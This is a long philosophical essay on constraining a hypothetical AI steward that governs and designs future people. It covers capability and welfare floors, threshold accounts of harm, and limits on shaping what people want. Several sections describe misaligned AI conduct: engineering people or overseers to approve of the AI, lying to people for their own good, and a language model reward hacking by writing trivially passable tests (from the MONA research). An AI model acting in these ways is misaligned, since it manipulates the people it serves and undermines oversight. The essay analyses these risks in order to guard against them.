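*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that Shulman and Bostrom confuse a single mind being better than a human at converting resources into welfare with a group of minds outweighing humans because there are so many of them. The distinction affects how populations rank, because copying a mind of average welfare raises the total but leaves the average unchanged, whereas making each mind happier raises both.

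Shulman and Bostrom don't want humans to lose everything. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. The third option is about 99.99% as good as possible for someone who cares only about total welfare. They think it may also be more than 90% as good as possible from an ordinary human perspective, because digital minds would create so much wealth. This split is an attractive bargain between humans and digital minds, but it doesn't settle which digital minds should exist. If welfare is measured by satisfied preferences, the 99.99% could go to minds that care only about the red button.

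Digital minds would also have to keep to the bargain once they greatly outnumber humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve it. They think the case for the bargain is stronger if these minds would endorse it, although the policy would be designed to produce that endorsement.

They do ask whether it is wrong to engineer minds so that they will consent, and point to two differences from engineering a child. Parents can leave a child's genes alone, but programmers may have no such default and must give a mind some preferences. And an engineered child might have buried desires that conflict with the implanted ones, whereas a digital mind could be free of such conflict. If programmers have no default, they can't avoid choosing, but that doesn't make the minds' later consent a reason for what they chose. Freedom from inner conflict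 removes a possible source of suffering, but it also removes evidence from which the programmers might have learned that they had chosen badly.

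## Minimum levels of capability or welfare

A steward that ranks populations by welfare has a reason to create whichever people score highest, including people it has made easy to please. A floor limits the steward to policies under which every person reaches level *F*. This removes that reason, because the steward gains nothing by exceeding the floor.

To apply the rule, the steward works out what each person living under a policy could do or be, and compares that with *F*. The non-identity problem doesn't arise, because the steward doesn't need to know whether the same person would have existed under another policy. The comparison also doesn't depend on whether the person is content, so the steward can't make a failing policy pass by changing what people want.

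Policies A, B and C have capability levels of 6, 8 and 2. If the floor *F* is 5, the steward must reject C and may choose either A or B. The floor doesn't rank A and B, so the steward needs another way to choose between them. Following the present generation's preference leads to B, by 7 to 5, while choosing the policy with the highest approval leads to A, by 9 to 8. Both methods keep their faults, but neither can now lead to C.

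The floor also stops a steward from reaching C gradually. In the earlier example, the steward moved the A-people's society to C in ten approved steps, each of which lowered capability by 0.4. With a floor of 5, the steward could take the first two steps, which lower capability to 5.6 and then 5.2, but not the third.

The result depends on the minimum, *F*. Any value above 2 and up to 6 gives the same result, but if *F* is 7, only B passes, and if *F* is 9, nothing does. Someone who wanted B could therefore get it by arguing for a slightly higher minimum.

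A floor addresses the loop through preferences only if it is defined by something other than preference satisfaction. If the floor is a level of welfare, and welfare means getting what one wants, the C-people score 10 and easily meet it.

### Capabilities and thresholds

Nussbaum's *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* describes Amartya Sen's proposal to judge a society by what people are actually able to do and to be, in contrast to the usual emphasis on economic growth. Income is a poor measure of this because people differ in how well they can turn it into real opportunities. Someone who uses a wheelchair may need far more money than a neighbour to get to work.

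In *The Capability Approach*, Robeyns and Byskov (2025) distinguish capabilities, such as being able to travel, from realised capabilities, such as travelling, which they call functionings. Somebody who is fasting eats as little as somebody who is starving, but could choose to eat.

Sen mainly uses capabilities to compare how well people are doing and leaves open which ones matter. Nussbaum argues that a theory of justice must name a definite set. A floor needs one too, since a steward can't check a policy against an unwritten list. Her list has ten entries: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with others; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. Nussbaum (2014) describes these as entitlements that all citizens can claim up to a specified threshold.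 She wants countries to write them into their constitutions, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, and a constitution that an AI enforces could include them too.

Ten separate thresholds are stricter than a single overall threshold. Policy A's level of 6 could be an average that combines good health with almost no political power, or one that includes a few people at 3. A steward that applied a threshold of 5 to every capability and every person might therefore have to reject A.

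In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), Nussbaum says that a capability combines "internal formation with external possibility". By this definition, a steward that leaves a library unlocked hasn't given people the capability to learn if it has made them unable to read. To meet a minimum level of capability, it has to take some care over how it designs and educates people, as well as over the laws they live under.

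In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum says her theory deliberately omits any overall assessment of a society's quality of life, even for comparison, because she doesn't want justice to depend on a complete account of what is valuable. She would therefore not be troubled that the floor leaves A and B tied, but a steward still has to choose between them.

### Harm when no better life was possible

The philosopher Lukas Meyer offers a theory that supports a minimum level of welfare. Ordinary notions of harm compare how you are with how you were before, or with how you would have been had the agent left you alone, so they don't cover people whose existence depends on the act.

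Meyer's notion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* sets out, replaces the comparison with a threshold. An act or omission harms a person only if all of these hold:

1. It causes or allows the person to come into existence below the threshold, or to be below it if they already exist.
2. The person would not be in that state if the agent had had nothing to do with them.
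3. The agent, if it can't avoid causing harm of this kind, fails to minimise it.

Suppose the threshold is 5 and a steward creates someone at 3. On a threshold view of harm, the steward has harmed this person because they are worse off than they ought to be, even though they could not have existed with a better life. *Threshold Conceptions of Harm and Non-Identity* calls this view one of the dominant ways around the non-identity problem.

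One can also keep the threshold without redefining harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the non-identity problem, the philosopher Bonnie Steinbock thinks it is hard to show that such a child has suffered harm, but argues that the parents have still wronged the child if its life falls short of a "decent minimum". A life meets that minimum only if it holds a reasonable promise of the things that make human lives good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships.

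Meyer's threshold can't be a full account of harm, because it leaves out harms to people who stay above it. If a thief takes a new convertible from a rich man's garage, the thief has obviously harmed him, even though he remains far above any plausible threshold. Similarly, a steward would harm somebody at 9 by pressuring them into an upload that leaves them at 6. The usual repair is to count an act as harmful if it puts someone below the threshold or leaves an existing person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

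This repair may conflict with Parfit's view that the two medical programmes matter equally. If the government cancels the pregnancy tests, the children fall below the threshold and are also worse off than they would have been. If it cancels the tests before conception, the children fall below the threshold but are not worse off than they would have been. On a natural reading, then, cancelling the pregnancy tests is worse. For a steward, the repair seems worth making despite this conflict, because a threshold alone would let it take almost anything from people who have plenty.

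Meyer's threshold gives a steward a reason not to create people who would fall below level *F*, but no reason to create people above it. Unlike a steward that maximises total welfare, one that follows this rule has no duty to fill the galaxy with people. The drawback is that an empty world also satisfies the rule, because nobody in it falls below *F*. A steward could therefore obey the rule by letting humanity die out comfortably, so it needs a separate reason to ensure that there are future people.

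### What creators owe the people they create

The philosopher David Velleman offers such a reason in *Persons in Prospect* (2008). He argues that respect for human life requires us to keep the human race from going extinct, but not to create any particular number of people. He thinks this respect also governs how we create them, because a child has a right to "good enough circumstances" at birth.

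Velleman's argument begins with an unusual view about self-interest. When you wonder how your life would have gone if your parents had moved abroad before you were born, you are thinking about someone whose experiences you can't remember or anticipate. Velleman concludes that this person's fate doesn't concern you in the way your own future does. So nothing people did before your birth can have harmed or benefited you, even if you would have existed whatever they did. Most philosophers would resist this. But if Velleman is right, a steward can't excuse a bad start by pointing out that the person would otherwise not have existed, because Velleman doesn't base the complaint on a comparison with another life the person might have had.

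Velleman bases parents' duty to their children on the difficulty of being human. People flourish by using capacities they have to learn, and they suffer if they fail to learn them. An infant can't learn them alone. Velleman compares having a child to pushing someone into the deep end of a swimming pool. Bystanders should help, but the person who did the pushing has the main duty to do so.

The person who struggles in the pool may later be glad to be alive. Velleman, like Harman, uses the case of the fourteen-year-old mother to explain why this doesn't cancel the complaint. He argues that the mother's love for her child and the child's love for himself both depend on acquaintance with a particular person, so neither could be a reason for creating the child before he existed. The child can therefore be glad to exist and still think that his mother should have waited. A steward that plans the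 C-people can't justify creating them by appealing to their future attachments either.

Velleman uses the phrase "good enough", but his standard is the best start we can give to children, whichever children we have, rather than any particular level of well-being. If capability measures how good a start is, this standard favors B over A. It would therefore decide between A and B where a minimum level doesn't, but it would also condemn A, whose people have decent opportunities and like their lives.

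His argument may also apply less well to minds that a steward designs. Velleman says that a cat, unlike a human, is born equipped for most of what makes its life go well. A steward could design people who are more like cats in this way. They would have no difficult skills to learn and little to fail at, so the steward would not be putting them in serious difficulty by creating them. Velleman can object that such lives lack much of what is valuable about being a person, but that objection depends on a view of what a person should be able to do, which is what a list of capabilities describes.

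### A floor under the AI's own conduct

In a June 2026 position paper, *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan use "floor" to mean a limit on what AI does, rather than a minimum level of capability or welfare guaranteed to people. They argue that developers should stop training AI to match the combined preferences of the public, and instead train it for competence above a floor of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They would let AI adapt to local values above this floor, but not to values that violate it.

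Kazeev and Phan draw on surveys and earlier research, and don't test a system trained in this way. In one survey, about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was common. Fewer than half of those in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work was never justifiable. In another survey, 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections were often the easiest way to get certain public services. Kazeev and Phan read such attitudes as sensible adaptations to bad institutions, and argue that an AI that adopts these attitudes would strengthen those institutions.

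Surveys like these show that people hold views which many would regret on reflection, but not that an AI trained on the proposed floor would improve matters. Still, the suggested mechanism, in which institutions shape wants that then support the institutions, is close to a steward's situation. The paper also cites research that found lower trust today among descendants of the African populations most exposed to the slave trades, which suggests that shaped attitudes can outlive their cause by centuries.

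A steward could meet all four of Kazeev and Phan's conditions and still choose C. It could be accurate about the C-people's prospects, be honest about having designed them, and follow predictable laws that permit the design. It could also count as competent, because Kazeev and Phan measure success by the user's own goals, and C-people easily achieve theirs.

Their floor is still useful alongside a floor for people. They point out that an AI rewarded for good outcomes may learn to lie to people for their own good, for instance by overstating how well a medicine works so that patients keep taking it. A fixed limit requiring honesty forbids such lies even when the results would be good. A steward under that limit couldn't report that everybody had reached *F* when it knew otherwise, which matters because any check on a floor depends heavily on the steward's reports.

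### Who writes the list

A list of capabilities needs a justification, just as a list of goods does. *Making Capability Lists* (Claassen 2011) contrasts Sen's proposal to select the list by democratic deliberation with Nussbaum's proposal to justify one by philosophical argument. Under a steward, democratic selection has the same circularity as relying on preferences, because a steward that influences the people who deliberate also influences the list.

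The philosophical answer has a different weakness, which is that philosophers' views are also shaped by their upbringing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* also reports Alison Jaggar's criticism that Nussbaum pays too little attention to unequal power. This criticism is relevant here because few relationships are as unequal as the one between a steward and the people it creates.

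Deliberation itself depends on prior values. Jansson (2015), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, points out that Sen treats deliberation as valuable before anybody has deliberated about it. That looks like a problem for Sen, but it also suggests that a list of minimum capabilities might start with what people need to revise the list themselves: the ability to learn, hear opposing views, organise and refuse. Someone who rejects these items and wants others to take the rejection seriously is relying on them.

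This partly protects a short list from the charge that it only reflects its authors' tastes. It supports the case for including education and free discussion better than the case for including play or contact with other species. It doesn't show how high the thresholds should be, or why people who never want to revise anything should need these abilities.

Kazeev and Phan answer the same objection to their own floor by saying that each item has an external benchmark. For example, whether a statement is accurate depends on the facts, not on how many people like it. Part of this reply also applies to a capability floor. Whether a woman can read, or can leave her village without her husband's permission, doesn't depend on what she has learned to expect. But no benchmark shows that reading belongs on the list. Kazeev and Phan add that their items help with almost any goal. That is true of reading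 for most humans, but the C-people's few goals may not require it.

Levine defends a single list in *Introducing the Capabilities Approach* by treating it as the start of an argument. People who disagree with an item should propose a better one, which makes the disagreement about what is good for humans. This reply is fair as long as the people arguing are independent of whoever set the list. So the first version should come from people who lived before the steward had any power, and later generations should be able to change it.

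A steward could still breed or persuade a majority that wants to lower the minimum. One safeguard would be to make the minimum much harder to lower than to raise. This would protect C-people even if they were content with less, but successive generations might add well-meant requirements until nobody could meet them all.

### Minds that a human list doesn't fit

An upload has no body to keep healthy in the ordinary sense and doesn't need food. If Nussbaum's list were read literally, every upload would either fall below the minimum for bodily health or meet it automatically because it cannot become ill.

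One way to adapt the list is to state its purposes more generally. Bodily health protects a person's ability to keep functioning, which for an upload means reliable hardware and protection from memory damage. Bodily integrity might become control over who may copy, pause or edit the upload. This approach works reasonably well for uploads of humans, because they still have human wants and fears. It works less well for a mind that splits into a thousand copies each morning and merges them at night, since we don't know whether "affiliation" would mean anything to it.

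Another way is to write a separate list for every kind of mind. But then the floor would depend on the design of the people it is supposed to protect, and a steward could create beings for whom it is trivial. If the list for a mind that wants only a red button pressed has "access to a button" as its single entry, the steward could meet that floor for a billion such minds with very few resources.

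So the list and its thresholds should be the same for every person the steward brings about, though people with different bodies may need different means of reaching them. This excludes some harmless and perhaps delightful minds, which is a real loss. The steward might also evade the requirement by creating beings just simple enough not to count as persons. To limit this, the steward shouldn't be allowed to count the approval of any being it exempts from the thresholds. It could still create such beings, but it couldn't use them to outvote anybody.

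### People just below the line

A person at 4.9 may have a good life and be very glad of it. A strict floor of 5 forbids the steward from creating this person but allows someone at 5 whose life is hardly different. Richard Arneson and others object that any such floor is arbitrary, and that our views about fairness don't suddenly change at one point on a scale.

Basic needs give part of an answer. Without food, people of any nationality or religion become apathetic, then suffer organ damage and die. The minimum marks roughly where such severe damage begins. But this argument supports only a minimum close to survival, and it depends on how human bodies work. A minimum high enough to exclude the C-people, who are healthy and calm, needs a different justification.

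Parfit raised a different objection, that people who are glad to exist would waive any right their creation had violated. We accept similar reasoning when a surgeon opens the chest of an unconscious patient who urgently needs heart surgery. Velleman's account of the fourteen-year-old's child answers this objection too. The surgeon also differs importantly from a steward, who selects the people and controls most of their circumstances. The surgeon had no healthier patient to substitute and didn't cause the heart disease.

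That difference also helps with the harder case of a couple who live in slavery and can't escape, and whose child would be a slave. If everyone has a right not to be born into slavery, the couple seem to do wrong by having a child. That is difficult to believe, so the right can't by itself settle whether they may have one. But a steward is more like the slaveholder than the couple, because it could change the conditions that put the child below the minimum. It would be a mistake to apply the steward's minimum to parents, who usually can't change those conditions.

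The rule also does not imply that people below the floor should not have been born, or that they matter less. Once they exist, the steward owes them help. Some philosophers set a very low threshold for whether creating someone is wrong and a higher one for how we should treat people afterwards. That seems humane for human parents, especially those expecting a disabled child. For a steward, a very low threshold at creation would again permit the C-people, who are at 2 by design, and the higher threshold would then require the steward to raise them to 5, when it would be simpler to require it to design them differently.

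In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) sets no minimum level of welfare, arguing instead that any suffering in a life gives us a reason not to create it, even if the life is well worth living. For example, Amy, who would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering, could complain about those six months. The happiness in a life can make creating it permissible, but never required. So if we are going to create people anyway, we can have a duty to create those who would suffer less.

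This deals with Depletion, and there is no sudden difference between 4.9 and 5. But it doesn't help against C. The C-people may suffer less than anybody, in which case Pummer's reasons count in C's favour. Their lives lack opportunity, but a person can lack opportunity without suffering.

### When some people can't reach the floor

Accidents and illness make it nearly impossible to guarantee everyone a minimum level of anything. Suppose a policy creates a million people, and each has an independent chance of one in 100,000 of falling below *F*. About ten of them will fall below it, and the chance that nobody does is roughly one in 22,000. A rule that requires certainty would forbid this policy and almost every other, and it would also forbid people from having children in the ordinary way.

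A sensible revision is to require that each person have a very high chance of reaching *F*, and that the steward help those who don't reach it. The first requirement should apply to each person separately, so that the steward can't justify giving a small group terrible prospects by citing a good average.

Emergencies may still arise in which no policy gives everyone that chance. Meyer's third condition then applies, and the steward does no harm in his sense as long as it minimises the harm. But it has to decide what to minimise. Suppose *F* is 5, one existing person is at 1, ten others are at 4.5, and the steward can run only one of three programmes.

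| Programme | People who reach 5 | Total shortfall left | Level of the worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the person at 1 to 3 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Raise all ten others to 4.8 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Raise four of the others to 5 | 4 | 7 | 1 |

A steward that maximises the number of people above the floor picks the third programme, and one that minimises the total shortfall picks the second. Both choices leave the worst-off person at 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intergenerational justice favours a rule that gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. For example, if the steward squares each shortfall before adding them up, the three programmes leave totals of 6.5, 16.4 and 17.5, so it picks the first.

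These rules are for people who already exist. If the steward uses total shortfall to decide whom to create, it would create one miserable person at −10, who is 15 points short, rather than twenty people at 4, whose lives are worth living but who are 20 points short in total. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius found this fault in critical-level utilitarianism, which treats every life below a certain level as making the world worse, and called it the "sadistic conclusion". Squaring the shortfalls doesn't fix this, because the same problem arises once there are 226 people at 4.

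### Strict priority or a heavy weight

Even when the steward can lift everyone to the floor, raising the last person to it may be very expensive. Suppose the floor is 5, one existing person is at 4.9, and a million are at 6. The steward can spend its budget either on raising the one person to 5 or on raising the million to 8.

If people below the floor have strict priority, the steward must help the one person, however small that person's gain and however large the second group. If each point below the floor instead counts as much as 1,000 points above it, helping the one person is worth 100 and helping the million is worth 2,000,000, so the steward helps the million. The weight would have to exceed 20 million for the steward to help the one person instead.

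Weighting looks much better here, but it permits things that a floor was supposed to prevent. Policy A puts everyone at 6. A second policy produces the same number of people but puts most of them at 8 and a few at 2. The few might be servants who make the others' comfort possible. Compared with A, each servant loses 3,001 weighted points, 1 for the fall from 6 to 5 and 3,000 for the fall from 5 to 2. Everyone else gains 2. The second policy therefore scores higher if there are more than about 1,500 other people for each servant.

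Strict priority forbids the arrangement at any ratio. A higher weight only makes the permitted group smaller, and a tiny fraction of trillions of people is still a great many.

The two cases differ in what the steward has to give up. In the first, somebody already exists and the steward must decide how much to spend on them. In the second, it can obey the floor just by not designing people who will live at 2. This suggests a strict rule for the prospects of people the steward creates, and a heavy weight for spending on people who fall below the floor anyway. Velleman draws a related distinction between what justifies creating a child and what would be adequate for a child who already exists and needs a home. A strict rule about creation could still make existing people give up a great deal, but this should seldom happen, because a steward usually has many possible populations to choose from.

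### Capability floors and welfare floors compared

Capabilities are easier to check from outside than feelings. An inspector can find out whether a town has a school, whether a court has ever ruled against the steward, and how long an exit permit takes. A minimum level of welfare depends on what people feel, and evidence of their feelings comes largely from reports and behaviour that a steward could design.

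But a real opportunity is harder to observe than a building. If nobody in a contented town has ever asked for an exit permit, the inspector can't tell from the records whether anyone could get one. To find out, the inspector could recruit volunteers at random to apply for permits, take the examinations and publish criticism, and then see what happens to them. Testing internal abilities means checking whether people can learn something when they have a reason to, which takes longer and requires their cooperation.

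Combining the results into one figure is also difficult. A capability level of 6 is convenient in an example, but an inspector can't add health to political freedom without deciding how much each is worth. Setting a separate threshold for each capability avoids most of this weighing and lets people dispute each pass or failure separately.

A minimum level of capability respects choice better than a minimum level of welfare. Derek, the would-be poet from earlier, wants a life that will make him miserable. A steward that had to keep everyone's welfare above a minimum would have a reason to stop him, perhaps by removing his ambition. A steward that had to protect his capabilities would make sure he could write poetry and could also give it up. The same applies to a monk who fasts or a climber who sleeps on cliffs. Children are an exception, since a child who never learns to read because she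 didn't feel like it will have fewer choices as an adult.

A minimum level of capability can still allow serious suffering. A mind could have every opportunity on the list and be in constant despair because of how the steward built it. Nussbaum's entries on health and emotions would rule out some of these cases, but it seems safer to add a low minimum level of welfare that forbids creating people whose lives are mostly misery. If this minimum applied only to how the steward designs people, and not to what they later choose, it would give the steward little excuse to interfere with Derek.

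Neither floor restricts what the steward can make people want above the minimum. Under a policy E, people would have a capability level of 8 but wants as few as the C-people's. They could study, travel, stand for office or vote the steward out, but the steward would have designed them never to want to. They would rate their own outcome at 10. Policy E passes a floor of 5, and even a floor of 8, so a steward that picks the most popular permitted policy will pick E. Preventing this requires a limit on how the steward shapes wants, such as a right to an open future, because the E-people already have every opportunity a floor could require.

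## Limits on how far the AI may shape people

Policy E is hard to reject under any rule based only on results, because the people it produces are both capable and content. The alternative is to restrict how the steward makes and raises people, however well they turn out.

### Banning influence altogether

Any governing AI will influence who is born through its tax and housing policies, and what people want through its schools. It therefore could not obey the simplest restriction, which would forbid all such influence.

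Small effects on births also grow over generations. Suppose a housing policy changes when some couples conceive, so that 1% of the next generation are people who would not otherwise have existed. In any later generation, a child would have existed anyway only if both parents would have. If people pair off at random, the share who would have existed anyway is at most 99% in the first generation, 98% in the second, 96% in the third and about 0.6% in the tenth.

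A ban that covered only people's wants would also fail. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment in which Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw. The emotions they expressed in their own posts shifted, although nobody had tried to persuade them of anything. Carroll and colleagues' unanimity rule comes close to a ban and usually permits only inaction, which isn't an option for a government.

If the ban were read instead as an order to keep people's wants as they are, obeying it would itself strongly influence them. Citing the philosopher L. A. Paul's work, Tomašev and colleagues warn that holding people to their current values may prevent transformative experiences, which change what a person cares about.

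### Effects the AI may have but not seek

A weaker rule allows the steward to affect who is born and what they want, but forbids it to choose a policy because of the approval the policy will produce. The steward may build a school to teach children to read, even if the pupils grow up liking it as a result, but not in order to be liked.

An AI's designers can try to write a limit on shaping people into its objective, whereas with human officials we would have to guess at motives. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows how, generalising a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation, as political beliefs are. Its method uses a diagram of causes and effects that runs from the AI's action to its reward. One path might go through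 better housing, and another through what people want. The AI gets credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. The method does this by scoring each action as though people's wants had developed as they would have under some default action.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a toy world where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent that ignores the causal path through the person's position values the short way as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short way.

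A steward with this kind of objective would have no reason to create C-people to gain their approval. But if C-people came about by accident, the steward would serve them and have no reason to avoid repeating the accident. It would also gain nothing by stopping a company that was persuading citizens to adore the government, because the objective gives no credit for affecting what people want, even when the effect is protective.

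Another difficulty is that a steward which ignores the path through people picks whichever of A, B and C the designers made the default. Let *V*ₐ(*b*) be, as before, the value of policy *b* from the standpoint that exists if the steward takes *a*. This steward picks the policy with the highest *V*_d(*a*), where *d* is the default, so it compares entries only within the default's row, and each of the three policies ranks first in its own row. A steward that seeks approval instead picks the policy with the highest *V*ₐ(*a*), which is C.

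Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways of setting a default: simulate a policy the designers trust, use a rule for how wants usually develop, or freeze wants as they are now. The first two have the same problem as the uninfluenced baseline, because somebody must decide what would have happened to people under a different government. Freezing the present generation's wants leads to B.

### Where the objective leaks

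The designers might reward the steward for something other than approval, and use the rule only to keep approval from influencing its choices. Approval can still influence them through anything that varies with it. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes an AI that chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game, with the goal of getting those players to buy expensive weapons. A longsword and a flashy mace are equally good, but the mace costs more. A player who loses to an opponent with a mace comes to overrate maces and also starts learning how to fight with one.

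The designers tell the AI to predict sales as though the player's opinion of the weapons hadn't changed. But in the AI's data, players come to overrate the mace whenever they learn to use it, and only then, so the AI may attribute the sales to the skill and keep choosing the mace-wielding opponent. A commenter replied that the designers could treat skill the same way, but conceded that repeating this for every such variable would gradually leave the AI unable to pursue sales.

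For a steward, the stand-in might be public order. If the designers forbid it to seek approval but reward it for low crime and few lawsuits against the government, it will find that docile people commit fewer crimes and sue less often.

People's wants can also change without anyone intending it. Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in a simulated news feed where users come to like whatever they see. It slowed the drift in users' tastes without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate, but it didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. They therefore also require the delicate part to be "stable", meaning that unintended effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political preferences may be stable because these already withstand competing pressures, but a steward without rivals would remove much of that competition.

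*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) later applied path-specific objectives to deception in two simple games, along with a "shield" that replaces an unsafe policy with a safe one.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes the incentive to plan for future rewards instead of the incentive to use one path. The AI learns only from the immediate reward for each step and an overseer's approval, which depends on how useful the step looks for the future, not on what happens later. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then a program to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Under MONA, it scored lower on the reward it was trained for, but its programs did much better on a separate set of good tests.

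A steward that creates the people who will judge it is much like a model that writes its own tests. Under MONA, their later approval would add nothing to the steward's reward for creating them. The steward could still gain by misleading the overseers about its next step, and if overseers waited for outcomes before approving, the original incentive could return. The method may also miss good plans that overseers can't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of the time because they thought the risks from those systems were too limited to justify losing such plans. After a century, the overseers would also be people who had grown up under the steward, and removing the reward for having shaped them wouldn't make them independent of it.

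### A right to an open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until the child is old enough to use them. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) repeats his example that cutting off a child's legs violates its right to walk in the future. Feinberg wanted courts to send children into adulthood with as many opportunities as possible.

If the right concerns only opportunities, it adds little to a floor, and policy E respects it. Feinberg also held that upbringing should strengthen a child's own natural tendencies, which is good advice for unmusical parents of a musical child. But the steward chose the E-people's natural tendencies, so strengthening them would make the E-people even less likely to travel or stand for office.

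To exclude E, the right would have to cover the ability to come to want new things. A test could raise people of the same design in very different surroundings. Ordinary children would grow up to want different things, whereas the E-people would all want much the same things. But people who can easily acquire new wants may also be easier to manipulate, so this version of the right also needs some protection against manipulation.

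Millum, in *No right to an open future*, finds no compelling argument for a child's right to an open future, and holds that the child's interests and less controversial rights support whatever is sound in the idea. That may well be true of children. For the E-people, though, appealing to interests reopens the dispute about welfare, since on some theories their interests could hardly be better served. *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* (2006) reports that philosophers also disagree about whether selecting a child's genes threatens its open future at all.

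### The author of one's own life

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas raises an objection in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) that applies even to generous designs. Writing about parents who might choose their children's genes, he holds that people must be able to see themselves as authoring their own life histories and treat one another on the same basis. Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?* summarises his complaint as being that a designer denies the designed person the right to endorse or reject the designer's project. A child can argue with a pushy father about his plans, but arguing cannot change genes that have already been chosen.

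New Humanist's *Getting better all the time* quotes Habermas's phrase "the undivided author of his own life" and replies that earlier generations' decisions have always determined what bodies, minds and world people inherit. Metapsychology's review of Habermas's *The Future of Human Nature* adds that upbringing starts at birth, when a child can't understand it, so it is no more a conversation than gene selection is. It also notes that people let parents put very young children through intensive tennis training. McConnell (2010), in *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, tries to explain why objections like Habermas's resonate with so many people, but concludes that they fail.

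These replies seem right to me as a defence of parents, but they are weaker as a defence of a steward. Parents shape a child alongside friends, teachers and luck, and the child usually leaves home and outlives them. A steward could design the child, run its school, and still be governing when the child is ninety. Habermas's standard is too high, since nobody is the sole author of their own life, but it is reasonable to ask that no other single party decide most of it.

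A steward could give up some of its control over who will exist and what they will be like by selecting embryos at random or drawing a digital mind's traits by lot, but it would still set the odds.

### Opportunities that nobody will use

Another way to remove the reward for making people easy to please is to value what they are free to do, whatever they prefer. *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (Sugden, 2005) defends such a standard, starting from evidence that many preferences are too unstable to judge policies by. In an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, people considered a payment based on the first three digits of their social security number, then named the lowest payment they would accept for listening to an annoying noise. Those with numbers above the median asked for 60% more than those below it.

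Sugden's main example is Joe, who can buy a lottery ticket for £11 and later sell it back for £9. The ticket has a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000. Joe likes risk when he is unhappy and dislikes it when he is happy, so he may buy the ticket in one mood, sell it in the other, and lose £2. If we judged by his preferences in either mood, or by a weighted average of the two, we would take away his chance to buy or his chance to sell. Sugden thinks Joe can reasonably value having both, because he can then do what he wants at each moment.

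This looks promising for a steward, which couldn't improve its record just by making people content. But the exact rule depends on "potential preferences", meaning the preferences a person might have. One option weakly dominates another if it ranks at least as high under every potential preference. One set of options is at least as good as another if, for every option in the second set, the first set contains an option that weakly dominates it.

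Suppose an E-person can stay at home or travel. If they would rank staying at least as high as travelling under every preference they might have, then staying weakly dominates travelling, and having both options is no better than being able only to stay. By Sugden's rule, the E-people would therefore lose nothing if the steward abolished travel. The steward could then remove every other opportunity they were certain not to use, until they had no more opportunities than the C-people.

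Counting every preference that a human being might have would restore the value of travel. But Sugden wants each person to judge value from their own point of view, and accepts that not everyone will value freedom as he does. If the E-people don't, somebody else would have to supply the wider list of preferences. So the standard protects fickle people like Joe much better than it protects people whose wants a designer has fixed.

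### Five conditions on changing what people want

*Constructive Alignment* proposes five conditions that any AI influence on preferences should meet. It is mainly about people who already exist, and the conditions are useful in their case. For example, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist would probably break the third and fourth. But the AI's influence on what the C-people want can meet all five.

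| Condition | What it requires | How the C-people satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Passing wants, goals, commitments and values conflict no more than a set amount | They have few wants, which fit together |
| Reflective endorsement | People looking back have no more than a set amount of regret | They rate their outcome at 10 |
| Bounded influence | The AI shifts preferences only so fast and so far from a baseline | They had no earlier preferences to shift |
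| Epistemic integrity | The AI doesn't worsen factual errors that affect preferences | The steward tells them the truth |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the AI is of what people want, the more it preserves their options | The steward designed their wants, so it is sure |

The condition on bounded influence also becomes stricter the longer the AI governs. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance at time *t* between the preferences expected under the AI's policy and those expected under the baseline. Each Δ(*t*) must stay within a limit, and their sum over all times must stay within a budget. The sum counts a lasting shift again at every step, so a shift of 0.1 uses up 10 units over a hundred yearly steps and 100 units over a thousand. Unless someone resets the budget, the condition eventually rules out any lasting influence.

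The formula also compares averages. If a policy were equally likely to make someone a fervent supporter or a fervent opponent of the steward, the expected preference might stay unchanged, and the formula would then count the policy as having no influence.

*Constructive Alignment* deliberately leaves open how to measure distance, how much influence to tolerate, and which baseline to use. It suggests that the right baseline for an AI tutor might be a human tutor. Leaving these choices open is sensible in a first sketch, but whoever makes them can largely decide whether a steward passes.

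### Who certifies the steward

The people living under a policy could certify it themselves, but the policy may have caused them to endorse it. In a case Pettigrew discusses, a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push someone into adopting a child. The new parent comes to love the child and, when he learns about the methods, says he is happy the government used them. The government's influence therefore passes a test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for nudges, which is whether the person approves of both the influence and the resulting decision. Yet the government seems to have violated the parent's autonomy.

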